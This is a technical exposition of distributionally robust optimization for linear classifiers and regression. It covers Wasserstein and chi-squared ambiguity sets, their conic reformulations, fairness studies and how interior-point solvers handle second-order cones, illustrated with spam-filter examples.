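### One cone for the hinge loss

Let m_i = y_i(w·x_i + b) be the margin of example i, and let ‖w‖* be the dual norm of w. If labels are fixed and features can take any value, the adversary can move x_i by any vector v. The term for example i is

sup over v of [max(0, 1 − m_i − y_i w·v) − λ‖v‖].

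1. The supremum of a maximum is the larger of two suprema, so we can treat the two pieces of the hinge loss separately.
2. The flat piece gives −λ‖v‖, which is largest at v = 0, where it is 0.
3. On the sloping piece, the best v of length r raises the loss by r‖w‖*, which gives 1 − m_i + r(‖w‖* − λ).
4. If λ is below ‖w‖*, this grows without limit as r increases. Otherwise r = 0 is best, which gives 1 − m_i.

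The term is therefore infinite for λ < ‖w‖* and equal to the ordinary hinge loss for every larger λ. Since λε should be as small as possible, the best price is λ = ‖w‖*, and

worst expected loss = (1/N) Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i) + ε‖w‖*.

With a Euclidean cost, training is the SOCP

minimise εt + (1/N) Σ_i ξ_i subject to ‖w‖ ≤ t, m_i ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every i,

with a single cone of dimension d + 1. With an ℓ∞ or ℓ1 cost it is an LP.

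For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and three spam emails with losses 0, 0.6 and 2, the average loss is 0.87. A radius of 0.1 adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the worst expected loss is 1.37. The adversary can reach it by moving the third email 0.3 against w, which raises that email's loss by 1.5.

### Label flips

A spam filter's training labels may be wrong. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, let the adversary change a label at a cost of κ per unit of probability, in addition to the cost of moving the features. For the hinge loss, the problem becomes

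minimise λε + (1/N) Σ_i s_i subject to ‖w‖* ≤ λ, s_i ≥ max(0, 1 − m_i) and s_i ≥ 1 + m_i − κλ for every i.

The last constraint covers the flipped label, which changes the margin from m_i to −m_i. It is linear, so the program still needs only one cone.

In the example, the classifier gets the first email right with the largest margin, 5, so flipping that email's label raises the loss the most, from 0 to 6. If κ = 0.5, a flip raises the loss by 12 per unit of cost, whereas moving features raises it by only 5. The adversary therefore uses its whole budget of 0.1 to flip the label on 60% of the first email's probability, which raises the worst expected loss to 2.07. For this classifier, flipping labels is no better than moving features once κ reaches 1.2.

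### Limits on the features

Pixel values lie in a known range, and many other features cannot be negative. Such limits can lower the worst expected loss. Suppose there is one feature between −2 and 2, with a spam email at 2 and a non-spam email at −2, and the classifier has w = 1 and b = 0. If we ignore the limits, a radius of 0.5 gives a worst expected loss of 0.5, because the adversary can move a tiny share of the spam extremely far. With the limits, the spam can move no farther than −2, which raises its loss from 0 to 3 over a distance of 4. The adversary then gains 0.75 per unit of distance instead of nearly 1, so the worst expected loss is 0.375.

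If the limits are linear inequalities Cx ≤ h, the sloping piece of example i acquires a vector p_i of non-negative multipliers, one for each inequality. With fixed labels, the constraints become

1 − m_i + p_i·(h − Cx_i) ≤ s_i, s_i ≥ 0 and ‖Cᵀp_i + y_i w‖* ≤ λ.

The vector inside the norm now differs between examples, so a Euclidean cost gives N cones. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, with two limits per pixel, the multipliers alone add about 94 million unknowns. Allowing label flips doubles the number of cones and multipliers. Setting every p_i to zero recovers the norm penalty, so ignoring the limits is always safe but may be too cautious.

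### Other losses and kernels

Logistic loss also gives the average loss plus ε‖w‖*. Its slope never exceeds 1, so moving an example by r raises its loss by at most r‖w‖*. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to this rate by moving a small share of an example's probability mass very far, where the slope approaches 1. The penalty needs one second-order cone, but each example's loss needs two exponential cones, or four with label flips, because s ≥ log(1 + e^(−m)) means e^(−s) + e^(−m−s) ≤ 1.

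In regression the adversary may also move the targets. If the transport cost is the Euclidean distance between pairs (x, y), the penalty for the absolute error is ε√(‖w‖² + 1), the same square root as in robust least squares. The squared error has no finite worst case when features are unbounded and the transport cost is a distance. Moving a share γ of an example by r/γ has the same transport cost for every γ, but adds a squared error of order r²/γ, which grows without limit as γ shrinks.

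For kernel methods, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues place the ball in feature space, where a bound on the length of the weight vector is again a single second-order cone constraint. For a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1, a ball of radius √2·ε in feature space covers a ball of radius ε in the input space. For polynomial kernels of degree two or more, there is no such guarantee unless the inputs are bounded, because distances in feature space can grow faster than distances between inputs.

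### Squared transport cost

If the cost is the squared distance, long moves become expensive. Let δ be the limit on the average squared distance, so that √δ plays the part of a radius. (From here on δ is a budget, not a perturbation.) On the sloping piece of the hinge loss, the adversary now maximises r‖w‖ − λr², which gives ‖w‖²/(4λ) at r = ‖w‖/(2λ). The duality theorem then gives the constraints s_i ≥ 0 and

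‖w‖² ≤ 4λ(s_i − 1 + m_i),

which is one rotated cone per example. Since ‖w‖ and λ are the same for every example, we can replace these with the single rotated cone ‖w‖² ≤ 4λq and the linear constraints s_i ≥ 1 − m_i + q. Limits on the features would put a different vector in each cone, and the N cones would have to stay separate.

With √δ = 0.1, the worst expected loss for the three emails is 1.27. The adversary doesn't move the first email, because its margin is too large, and moves each of the other two by 0.12. The added loss is √δ‖w‖ times the square root of the share of emails that move, or 0.1 × 5 × √(2/3) = 0.41. This share depends on the classifier, so the added loss is not the usual norm penalty.

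Squared loss suits a squared cost. Let r_i be the residual of example i. For fixed targets and λ > ‖w‖², the best move changes the term for example i from r_i² to r_i²λ/(λ − ‖w‖²). This again fits into rotated cones, namely ‖w‖² ≤ λu and r_i² ≤ s_i(1 − u) for every i. We can also solve for λ by hand. Writing λ = ‖w‖² + a and MSE for the mean squared error, the dual objective is

MSE + δ‖w‖² + aδ + ‖w‖²MSE/a.

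The last two terms are smallest at a = ‖w‖√(MSE/δ), where they add up to 2√δ‖w‖√MSE. The worst expected squared error is therefore

(√MSE + √δ‖w‖)².

If the residuals are 1, −2 and 2, ‖w‖ = 0.5 and √δ = 0.4, the mean squared error is 3 and the worst case over the ball is (1.732 + 0.2)² = 3.73. The adversary reaches it by moving each example in proportion to the size of its residual, by 0.23, 0.46 and 0.46. If each example could instead move by at most 0.4, as in adversarial training, the worst case would be 3.71. The worst case over the ball is slightly larger because the adversary can move the example with the smallest residual less and the other two more.

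Chu and colleagues obtain the upper bound from the triangle inequality for the root mean square, without duality. Moving the examples can therefore raise the root mean squared error by at most ‖w‖ times the root mean square distance. Their result covers other powers in the same way, including the squared hinge loss.

Minimising the square root of the worst case, √MSE + √δ‖w‖, gives the same w and is an SOCP with only two cones, one for the residuals and one for the weights. With an ℓ∞ cost, the penalty becomes √δ times the ℓ1 norm of w, and the problem is the square-root lasso.

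### Is this more than regularisation?

For the hinge loss with fixed labels, unbounded features and an unsquared cost, the robust problem reduces to adding a norm penalty that practitioners already use. Tuning this penalty by cross-validation already searches the same family of classifiers, so a cone program over a ball of distributions will not find a better one. One can also choose a cost to justify a penalty after the fact. Chu and colleagues obtain exactly the ridge penalty by setting the cost of moving z′ to z to ‖z − z′‖ × ‖z + z′‖, where z is the whole pair (x, y). Under this cost, moving a point to its mirror image −z has zero cost, which is hard to defend as a description of errors in data.

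Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, identify the losses for which a Wasserstein ball gives exact regularisation and prove that no others do. Label flips, limits on the features, and the hinge loss with a squared cost all give cone programs that are not equivalent to adding a norm penalty to the ordinary loss. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out that the usual penalty corresponds to an infinite κ, and so to the assumption that every training label is correct. They also give convex programs that find a worst distribution for a given classifier, which can be used to stress-test it.

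Robustness to the ball also differs from robustness to an adversary who moves whole examples. Suppose that this adversary can move the N examples by distances ‖v_i‖ that average at most ε, with labels fixed and features unbounded. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the worst loss over the ball is at least the worst loss under these movements. The two are equal if, for every w, some training example lies where the loss is steepest. For the hinge loss, this means that the data are not separable, which Xu and colleagues also assume in their theorem on aggregate perturbations.

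On separable data, the ball gives a strictly larger worst loss than moving whole examples does. In the earlier example with emails at 2 and −2, w = 1 and no limits on the feature, moving one whole email by 1 creates no loss. But moving a share γ of it by 1/γ gives an expected loss of (1 − γ)/2, which approaches 0.5 as γ shrinks. Logistic loss never meets the condition, because its slope approaches its maximum but never reaches it. When the condition fails, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues know of no efficient way to compute the worst loss for whole examples, while the worst loss over the ball remains a convex problem. The ball is therefore easier to solve, but it includes distributions in which a tiny fraction of the emails has absurd feature values.

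### Choosing the radius

If the ball contains the true distribution with probability 95%, the worst expected loss over the ball is an upper bound on the true expected loss with at least that probability, for all classifiers at once. Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin bounded the distance between the empirical and true distributions when the true distribution has light tails. For N examples with d ≥ 2 features, their bound leads to a radius proportional to N^(−1/(d+1)). Halving this radius takes 2^(d+1) times as much data, or 2,048 times as much for ten features. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, N^(−1/785) is 0.986, so the data hardly shrink the ball.

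A much smaller radius is usually enough. The worst expected loss over the ball only has to be at least the true expected loss for the classifiers under consideration, which can happen even if the true distribution lies outside the ball. A linear classifier depends on x only through a single score, and the error in an average over N examples is of order N^(−1/2), where N^(−1/2) is about 0.004 for the 60,000 images. Blanchet and colleagues showed that radii of this order are asymptotically optimal, although such balls are too small to contain the true distribution with any fixed confidence. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved a finite-sample bound with this rate for bounded weights. Wu and colleagues extended the rate to transport costs that are any power of the distance and to many risk measures other than the expected loss, but their proof relies on the decision being linear in the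 data.

These rates describe how the radius should shrink as N grows, but they omit constants that depend on the unknown distribution. A user therefore has to choose the radius at one value of N, for example with a validation set.

### Learning the shape of the ball

The transport cost sets the shape of the ball, as the matrix P did for an ellipsoid. With the cost ‖Lᵀ(x − x′)‖, where L is an invertible matrix, the penalty for the hinge loss becomes ε‖L⁻¹w‖. For w = (3, 4) and L = I, the penalty is 5ε, and doubling the cost of moving the second feature lowers it to 3.61ε. At L = I, the penalty falls at a rate of 1.8ε as the first diagonal entry of L increases and 3.2ε as the second increases, so a slight tightening of the ball helps more along the second feature.

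Setting a very high transport cost for every move would remove both the penalty and the protection. Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, therefore choose the ball's shape to minimise the worst expected loss, while requiring that the ball contain the true distribution with a chosen probability. Since that distribution is unknown, they estimate the probability by drawing new datasets from the training data with replacement and counting how many lie within the radius of the original.

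For each trial shape, the solution of the cone program satisfies optimality conditions that depend on the shape. Differentiating these conditions shows how fast the solution changes with the shape, so a gradient method can adjust the shape and solve again. The solution may have kinks where ordinary derivatives do not exist, and there Ohnemus and colleagues use a generalised derivative. Assuming that each cone program has a unique solution, they prove that the method converges to a critical point, which need not be the best shape. They apply the method to portfolio choice and linear regression.

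*Differentiable Distributionally Robust Optimization Layers* (Ma, Ning and Du, 2024) uses a learning model to predict the ambiguity set from the current context, such as today's weather. The paper's main sets limit the expected values of functions that second-order cones can represent, and it extends the method to Wasserstein balls. Under its assumptions, finding the worst expected cost is an SOCP, and the model is trained on the cost of the final decisions instead of the accuracy of a forecast. This training works when the decisions can vary continuously, but a yes-or-no decision stays the same under most small changes to the set and then jumps, so its derivative doesn't help. The paper therefore replaces the discrete part with a smooth approximation that weights all feasible choices, and estimates its gradient by sampling.

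### Whole-number decisions

Whole numbers can enter a Wasserstein problem even when the classifier itself is continuous. Suppose that the filter must give the correct answer with probability at least 80% under every distribution in the ball. The adversary needs to push 20% of the probability across the boundary, and the cheapest way is to start with the closest emails. Email i is at distance max(0, m_i)/‖w‖. If there are ten emails and the two closest are at distances 0.3 and 0.5, pushing them across costs (0.3 + 0.5)/10 = 0.08, so the filter tolerates any smaller radius. After multiplying by ‖w‖, the requirement is

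ε‖w‖ ≤ (1/N) × the sum of the smallest 20% of the values max(0, m_i).

The left side fits in a cone. The max on the right side breaks convexity because it counts an email on the wrong side as 0 instead of a negative number. Without the max, the right side would be concave in w and b, and the constraint would be convex. An exact formulation can use a 0–1 variable for each email to record whether it is on the wrong side, which gives a mixed-integer SOCP. Solvers typically let these variables take any value between 0 and 1, solve the resulting SOCP, and then split the problem into cases, each with its own SOCP. With 20 emails there are about a million combinations of 0–1 values, although good bounds usually rule out many of them.

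*A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Tian and Zeng, 2026) explains that duality-based reformulations can become hard to solve as models grow more complicated. If at least h of I inequalities must hold with high probability, a direct dual formulation of the kind the paper studies for moment sets may need one block of constraints for each way of choosing h items from I + 1. For h = 10 and I = 20, that is 352,716 blocks. The paper's method instead works with a finite list of scenarios. It finds a worst-case distribution for the current solution, adds the scenarios to which that distribution assigns positive probability, and solves again. In experiments with moment sets and Wasserstein balls, it solved cases for which the compact reformulations were unavailable or computationally difficult. The method avoids the large dual formulation, but with probability constraints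 the problem in each round still has 0–1 variables for every scenario on the list and requires a search over combinations.

Another option is to do the slow computation in advance. Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson (2026), in *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making*, train a linear rule that turns a forecast into yes-or-no decisions, such as which power plants to switch on. Training chooses the rule together with a feasible decision for every past scenario, so it needs one 0–1 variable per decision per scenario. Applying the rule then takes only a multiplication and a comparison with 0.5.

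In their small example, the decision 1 is optimal when a number θ is at most 0.4 or between 0.7 and 0.8, and infeasible otherwise. A linear rule fitted to the optimal decisions chooses 1 at θ = 0.5 and 0.6, where it is infeasible. The rule trained with the constraints is always feasible, but it fails to choose 1 at 0.7 and 0.8, where 1 is optimal.

Pourahmadi and colleagues then require each constraint to hold with a chosen probability under every distribution in a Wasserstein ball. To use the formula for the distance to the boundary, they let the decisions take fractional values inside the ball and allow uncertainty only in the constants of the constraints. They tested the method on scheduling power plants and allocating staff. The robust rule was more conservative when the test data followed the training distribution, but it lowered total cost by up to 76.5% when the distribution shifted,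 compared with a rule fitted to past optimal decisions. That baseline ignored the constraints during training, so some of the saving may come from including them rather than from the Wasserstein ball.

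## What if the adversary may only reweight the training examples?

A spam filter may receive the same kinds of email in use as in training, but in different proportions. If 5% of the training emails are in Welsh and the filter is then used in an office where half of them are, Welsh emails have half the weight in its average loss, up from 5% in training. We can prepare for such changes by keeping the N observed examples and letting an adversary change only their weights p_1, …, p_N, which must be non-negative and sum to 1. Ordinary training gives every example the weight 1/N. The worst expected loss is the largest value of Σ p_i ℓ_i over the weights that the adversary can choose, where ℓ_i is the loss on example i.

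Without a limit on the reweighting, the adversary would put all the weight on the example with the largest loss. A φ-divergence measures the change in the weights p_i as the average of φ(N p_i), where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews the estimators that follow from different choices of φ. Kuhn and colleagues write that Ben-Tal, den Hertog and others introduced φ-divergence ambiguity sets in 2013 in response to the weakness of moment sets.

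### The χ² ball

The choice φ(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives the χ² ball, which contains the weights that satisfy

(1/2N) Σ (N p_i − 1)² ≤ ρ/N.

Here ρ is the adversary's budget. Let u_i = p_i − 1/N be the change in weight i. The changes sum to zero, and the constraint limits the length of the vector u to √(2ρ)/N. Since subtracting the mean loss from every ℓ_i does not affect Σ u_i ℓ_i, the worst loss is

mean + the largest value of Σ u_i (ℓ_i − mean).

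By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most √(2ρ)/N times the length of the vector of deviations, which is √(N·variance). The worst loss is therefore at most

mean + √(2ρ·variance/N).

The adversary reaches this bound by making u proportional to the deviations, as long as no weight becomes negative.

Four examples with losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 have a mean loss of 2 and a variance of 3.5. With ρ = 1, the formula gives a worst-case mean loss of 2 + √1.75 ≈ 3.32, and the adversary's weights are about 0.06, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.53. With ρ = 2, the formula would require a weight of about −0.02 on the first example, but weights cannot be negative. For these losses, the formula is exact up to ρ = 1.75 and only an upper bound beyond that. At ρ = 2, the bound is 3.871 and the true worst-case mean loss is 3.869, with weights of about 0, 0.10, 0.24 and 0.66. Once ρ reaches 6, the adversary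 can put all the weight on the fourth example.

### One cone for the exact worst case

A threshold η on the losses takes care of the sign constraints. For any η, Σ p_i ℓ_i equals η + Σ p_i (ℓ_i − η), which is at most η + Σ p_i max(0, ℓ_i − η). By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the last sum is at most the length of p times the length of the vector of excesses max(0, ℓ_i − η). The χ² constraint limits the length of p to √((1 + 2ρ/N)/N), so

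worst loss ≤ η + √(1 + 2ρ/N) · √((1/N) Σ max(0, ℓ_i − η)²).

The best η makes this an equality. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) states this duality result for a family of divergences. The worst weights are proportional to the excesses. In the example, the best η is −0.65 for ρ = 1, so every training example keeps some weight. For ρ = 2 it is 0.26, and the training example with loss 0 gets zero weight.

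For a linear classifier with hinge loss, training becomes

minimise η + κt subject to ‖v‖ ≤ t, v_i ≥ ξ_i − η, v_i ≥ 0, ξ_i ≥ 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b) and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every i,

where κ = √((1 + 2ρ/N)/N). This is an SOCP with a single cone of dimension N + 1. The cone for a Wasserstein ball had dimension d + 1 because it bounded the weights of the classifier, whereas this one bounds the vector of excess losses. With 60,000 images it has 60,001 entries however many pixels they have.

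### Variance regularisation

The formula for small ρ adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses to their mean. One statistical reason to want this is that, under suitable conditions, the true expected loss is at most the average training loss plus terms of order √(variance/N) and 1/N, so a classifier with a slightly higher average but more even losses may have the better guarantee. Minimising the mean plus the standard deviation is hard because the standard deviation of a convex loss need not be convex. The worst reweighted loss is convex, however, because it is the maximum of weighted averages of convex functions.

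Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, prove that the worst average loss under reweighting is close to the mean loss plus √(2ρ·variance/N). If the losses lie in an interval of length M, the worst average never exceeds this sum and is at most 2Mρ/N below it. With enough data, the two are equal with high probability.

They also construct a problem where the robust estimate does better. The task is to estimate the median of data that take the values −1, 0 and 1, where 0 has probability 1/√N and the other two are equally likely. The true median is 0, but if more than half the sample equals 1, ordinary training chooses 1. For N of at least 20, the expected loss of the ordinary estimate exceeds the optimum by at least 1/√N with probability at least 8.8%. The excess for the robust estimate is at most 45 log N/N with probability at least 1 − 4/N. This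 bound is below 1/√N only when N is above about 330,000, so the example mainly demonstrates a faster rate. In well-behaved problems the robust estimate can be slightly worse than the ordinary one, because it has a bias of order √(ρ/N). The bias term of this order is zero in linear regression with Gaussian noise.

On real data, Duchi and Namkoong predicted whether an HIV-1 enzyme cuts a given string of amino acids. The enzyme cuts 1,360 of the 6,590 strings. They trained a logistic classifier on nine tenths of the data and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

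| Test result | Ordinary training | ρ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Error, all strings | 6.39% | 5.67% |
| Error, strings that are cut | 18.79% | 14.65% |
| Error, strings that are not cut | 3.17% | 3.32% |
| Average logistic loss | 0.171 | 0.303 |

The error on the rare class fell by about a fifth, while the error on the common class barely rose. The average logistic loss also rose, and the paper has no explanation for this. With ρ/N near 1.7, the adversary can spread all its weight evenly over any 23% of the training examples, slightly more than the share of the rare class. The improvement therefore came from heavy reweighting, well outside the range of small ρ. On 804,414 Reuters news documents, the classifier found 69% of the economics documents, the rarest of four categories, after ordinary training. This share rose steadily with ρ until ρ became too large.

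### Groups without labels

In the HIV data the rare class is known, but often nobody has recorded which group each example belongs to, as when some users of a speech recogniser speak a minority dialect. If a group makes up a share α of the training set, spreading all the weight evenly over its members gives a χ² divergence of ½(1/α − 1). A ball of at least that radius contains these weights for every group of share α or more, so the worst loss over the ball is at least the average loss of each such group. For α = 20% the radius is 2.

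*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea with a radius of ½(1/α − 1)² in the scaling used here, or 8 for α = 20%. This radius is larger than necessary when α is below one half. It stays fixed as N grows because it describes a possible change in the population, whereas the radius ρ/N in variance regularisation shrinks because it describes sampling error.

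Suppose nine people are at −1 and one is at 1, and we want a point θ close to everyone. The sum of distances is smallest at θ = −1, which leaves the tenth person at distance 2. If the adversary can put all the weight on any one person, the robust choice is θ = 0, where everyone is at distance 1.

Hashimoto and colleagues were concerned that the disadvantage could grow, because users whom a system serves badly leave, and the next version then trains on fewer of them and serves them worse. They simulated this with two groups of equal size and a logistic classifier retrained every round. With ordinary training, one group lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs, whereas accuracy stayed at about 80% with the χ² ball.

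Hashimoto and colleagues then built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, each estimated to be in either African-American English or Standard American English. Crowd workers each retyped tweets using one of ten systems, which were trained on different mixtures of the dialects with or without the χ² ball. They rated the system from 1 to 5 and reported whether they would keep using it. Hashimoto and colleagues used the 1,000 sets of answers to simulate how the two user populations would evolve. For the minority dialect, the χ² ball raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who stayed from 0.7 to 0.85, while the figures for the majority dialect fell slightly. The retention figures depend on stated intentions and a simulation, because the study did not follow real users over many rounds.

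Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the examples the adversary selects need not match any group that has suffered discrimination. The bound can also be loose, because a group with a low average loss may have a few members with very high losses, and the adversary will put its weight on them.

Both of these studies used gradient methods rather than a cone solver. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) analyses stochastic versions of these methods for χ² objectives.

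### Outliers and flexible models

A mislabelled email usually has a large loss, so the adversary gives it extra weight, just as it would an email from a neglected group. In the example with ρ = 1, if the fourth example were mislabelled, more than half of the total weight would fall on an error. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. On the original data, χ² training was unstable and less accurate than ordinary training. It became stable after they removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples that an ordinary model fitted worst. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, χ² training became much worse and ordinary training only slightly worse.

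Their remedy is to discard the small fraction of each batch with the largest losses before applying the χ² formula to the rest. The table gives each method's test accuracy on the group where it did worst. CelebA is a set of face photographs, and CivilComments is a set of online comments.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | χ² ball | χ² ball with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
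| CelebA | 53.9% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

The χ² ball helped a lot on CelebA, but average accuracy there fell from 95.0% to 83.9%. Trimming added only a small gain on that dataset, within the margin of error. All these figures depend on a validation set with group labels, which Zhai and colleagues used to choose the settings and the final model. The method is meant for data that lacks group labels, but they found no satisfactory way to choose a model without such labels. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the trimming algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

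Reweighting can also leave the classifier unchanged. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the worst reweighted loss depends only on the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong, and it never falls as that share rises. The classifier with the fewest training errors is therefore optimal with or without the adversary. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) proves results of this kind for classification with φ-divergences. Hinge and logistic losses also depend on the size of the margin, so reweighting can change the classifier, as in the HIV experiment.

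Reweighting can also have little effect on large neural networks, because a model that fits every training example has almost no loss under any weights. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that when a model has many more parameters than it needs, a broad class of methods that repeatedly reweight the examples ends up close to ordinary training, usually called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). *Contextures* (2025) concludes that reweighting needs strong regularisation, early stopping or a different loss to have an effect.

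### Inputs that nobody observed

An adversary who can only reweight the training emails cannot introduce new ones. If a classifier gives every training email a margin of at least 1, every hinge loss is zero, so the worst-case loss is also zero for every ρ. Yet changing one word might be enough to get a spam email through. To protect against such changes, the uncertainty set must allow the inputs to move, as a norm ball or a Wasserstein ball does.

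*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) allows new inputs without measuring distances between them. It uses an integral probability metric, which compares two distributions by the largest difference in a function's expected value, over a chosen class of functions. Here the functions are the loss functions of the possible decisions. The adversary may choose any distribution, within a bound on its second moments, under which no decision has an expected loss more than r above its average on the data. If the adversary could raise every decision's loss by the full r, the robust decision would be the same as the ordinary one. The two can differ because a single distribution has to respect the limit for all decisions at once.

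A suitable r shrinks roughly like 1/√N, and this rate does not worsen with the number of features. However, the approach needs a constraint for every possible decision, and there are usually infinitely many. Fang and colleagues enforce the limit only for a random sample of decisions, which enlarges the set, so the result remains conservative. If the loss is the maximum of several linear functions, the sampled problem is a tractable conic program.

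### Which set needs which cone?

The χ² ball around equal weights is a Euclidean ball of radius √(2ρ)/N, restricted to non-negative weights that sum to 1. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization over Time* (Aigner, Bärmann and colleagues, 2023) gives the reformulation for Euclidean balls around any weights and for kernel balls, in which shifting weight between similar examples can count as a smaller change than shifting it between dissimilar ones. Both kinds of ball put a single norm in the objective. If each weight instead has its own lower and upper limit, linear constraints are enough.

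Total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in weight, also needs only linear constraints. The adversary moves weight from the examples with the smallest losses to the one with the largest. For the losses 0, 1, 2 and 5, moving a quarter of the weight raises the expected loss from 2 to 3.25.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_i log(N p_i), contains a logarithm, which second-order cones cannot represent exactly. In *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications*, Kocuk (2020) writes the problem with one exponential cone per example. Unlike the second-order cone, the exponential cone is not its own dual. Kocuk notes that a practical interior-point method existed for it, but had not been proved to run in polynomial time.

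The table assumes a loss that linear constraints can represent, such as the hinge loss, and r is the radius of each set.

| Ambiguity set | Limit on the adversary | Problem class | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | a range for each p_i | LP | Aigner and colleagues |
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|p_i − 1/N\| ≤ r | LP | linear constraints and LP duality |
| χ² ball | (1/2N) Σ (N p_i − 1)² ≤ r | SOCP, one cone of dimension N + 1 | Duchi and Namkoong |
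| Euclidean or kernel ball | norm of the change in p ≤ r | SOCP, one cone | Aigner and colleagues |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | Σ p_i log(N p_i) ≤ r | N exponential cones | Kocuk |
| Targeted integral probability metric | no decision's expected loss rises by more than r | conic program after sampling; second-order cone approximation for two-stage linear losses | Fang and colleagues |

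## How do interior-point solvers exploit the cone?

Newton's method is designed for smooth functions, so it has trouble with the norms in these robust training problems. The gradient of ‖w‖ is w/‖w‖, which has length 1 everywhere except at w = 0, where it does not exist. The solution may lie at a point where one of the norms has no gradient. For example, if an email lacks only one feature, its ellipsoid adds a multiple of |w_j| to the constraint, where w_j is the weight of the missing feature. If the best value of w_j is zero, the slope of this term changes sign at the solution, so a step based on the slope on one side is wrong on the other.

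Squaring the constraint ‖u‖ ≤ t removes the kink and gives t² − ‖u‖² ≥ 0 with t ≥ 0, where both functions are smooth. But t² − ‖u‖² is not concave, and a general nonlinear solver uses only values and derivatives, so it cannot establish that the feasible region is convex. *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (Montoison, Shin et al., 2025) describes the usual remedy for non-convex functions, which is to add to the diagonal of the solver's Newton matrix until the eigenvalues have the right signs. Adding too much distorts the steps and slows convergence.

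### A barrier inside the cone

Interior-point methods keep each pair (u, t) strictly inside its cone by adding a barrier, a function that grows without limit at the boundary. The second-order cone has the barrier

−log(t² − ‖u‖²).

For u = (3, 4), the barrier is −2.4 at t = 6 and 4.6 at t = 5.001, and it goes to infinity as t approaches 5. Inside the cone it is smooth and convex, even at u = 0. With m cones, the solver works on the problem

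minimise f·x + μ × (sum of the m barriers)

for smaller and smaller positive numbers μ. The minimisers form a curve, the central path, which leads to a solution of the original problem as μ goes to zero.

For example, suppose u is fixed at (3, 4) and we want the smallest t, which is 5. The function t − μ log(t² − 25) is smallest at t = μ + √(μ² + 25). This is 6.10 for μ = 1, 5.10 for μ = 0.1 and 5.01 for μ = 0.01.

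A solver that does not know the optimum also needs to tell how close it is. It uses the dual problem, which has a pair (q_i, v_i) for each cone:

maximise −Σ(b_i·q_i + d_i v_i) subject to Σ(A_iᵀq_i + c_i v_i) = f and ‖q_i‖ ≤ v_i for every i.

Let u_i = A_i x + b_i and t_i = c_i·x + d_i. For any allowed x and dual pairs (q_i, v_i), the original objective minus the dual objective equals Σ(q_i·u_i + v_i t_i). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, q_i·u_i is at least −‖q_i‖‖u_i‖, which is at least −v_i t_i, so no term in the sum is negative. The dual objective is therefore a lower bound on the optimum, and the difference between the two objectives, called the duality gap, bounds how much the solver can still improve the original objective.

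On the central path, each cone contributes 2μ to the duality gap, whatever its dimension. In the example, the dual objective is 25/t, which is 4.90 at μ = 0.1. The gap is 0.20, so the optimum lies between 4.90 and 5.10.

### One iteration

Solvers do not follow the central path exactly. They take one Newton-like step, lower μ, and repeat. Domahidi, Chu and Boyd, in *ECOS*, describe this procedure for a small open-source solver, and Goulart and Chen (2024), in *Clarabel*, for a newer one that accepts more kinds of cone. Let s be the vector that lists all the pairs (t_i, u_i), and z the vector that lists all the dual pairs (v_i, q_i). Without equality constraints, each step solves linear equations of the form

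P Δx + GᵀΔz = r₁ and G Δx − W²Δz = r₂.

The matrix P holds the quadratic part of the objective, which is zero in an SOCP. G holds A_i and c_i with their signs reversed, and r₁ and r₂ depend on how far the current point is from the next target. The matrix W² has one block for each cone and zeros elsewhere.

In every iteration, the solver computes a new scaling matrix W from the current primal point s and dual point z. Nesterov and Todd proposed choosing W so that it maps the cone onto itself and satisfies Wz = W⁻¹s. For a single cone with s = (5, 3) and z = (5, −3), W has rows (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25), and both Wz and W⁻¹s equal (4, 0). This point is on the axis of the cone, which tends to leave room for a long step.

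The solver factors the matrix of this linear system once per iteration and uses the factors to compute two directions:

1. The predictor direction aims straight for a gap of zero. The solver finds the largest fraction α of this step that stays inside the cones.
2. The combined direction aims for a smaller gap that the solver can reach more safely, and corrects for the curvature that the predictor ignored.

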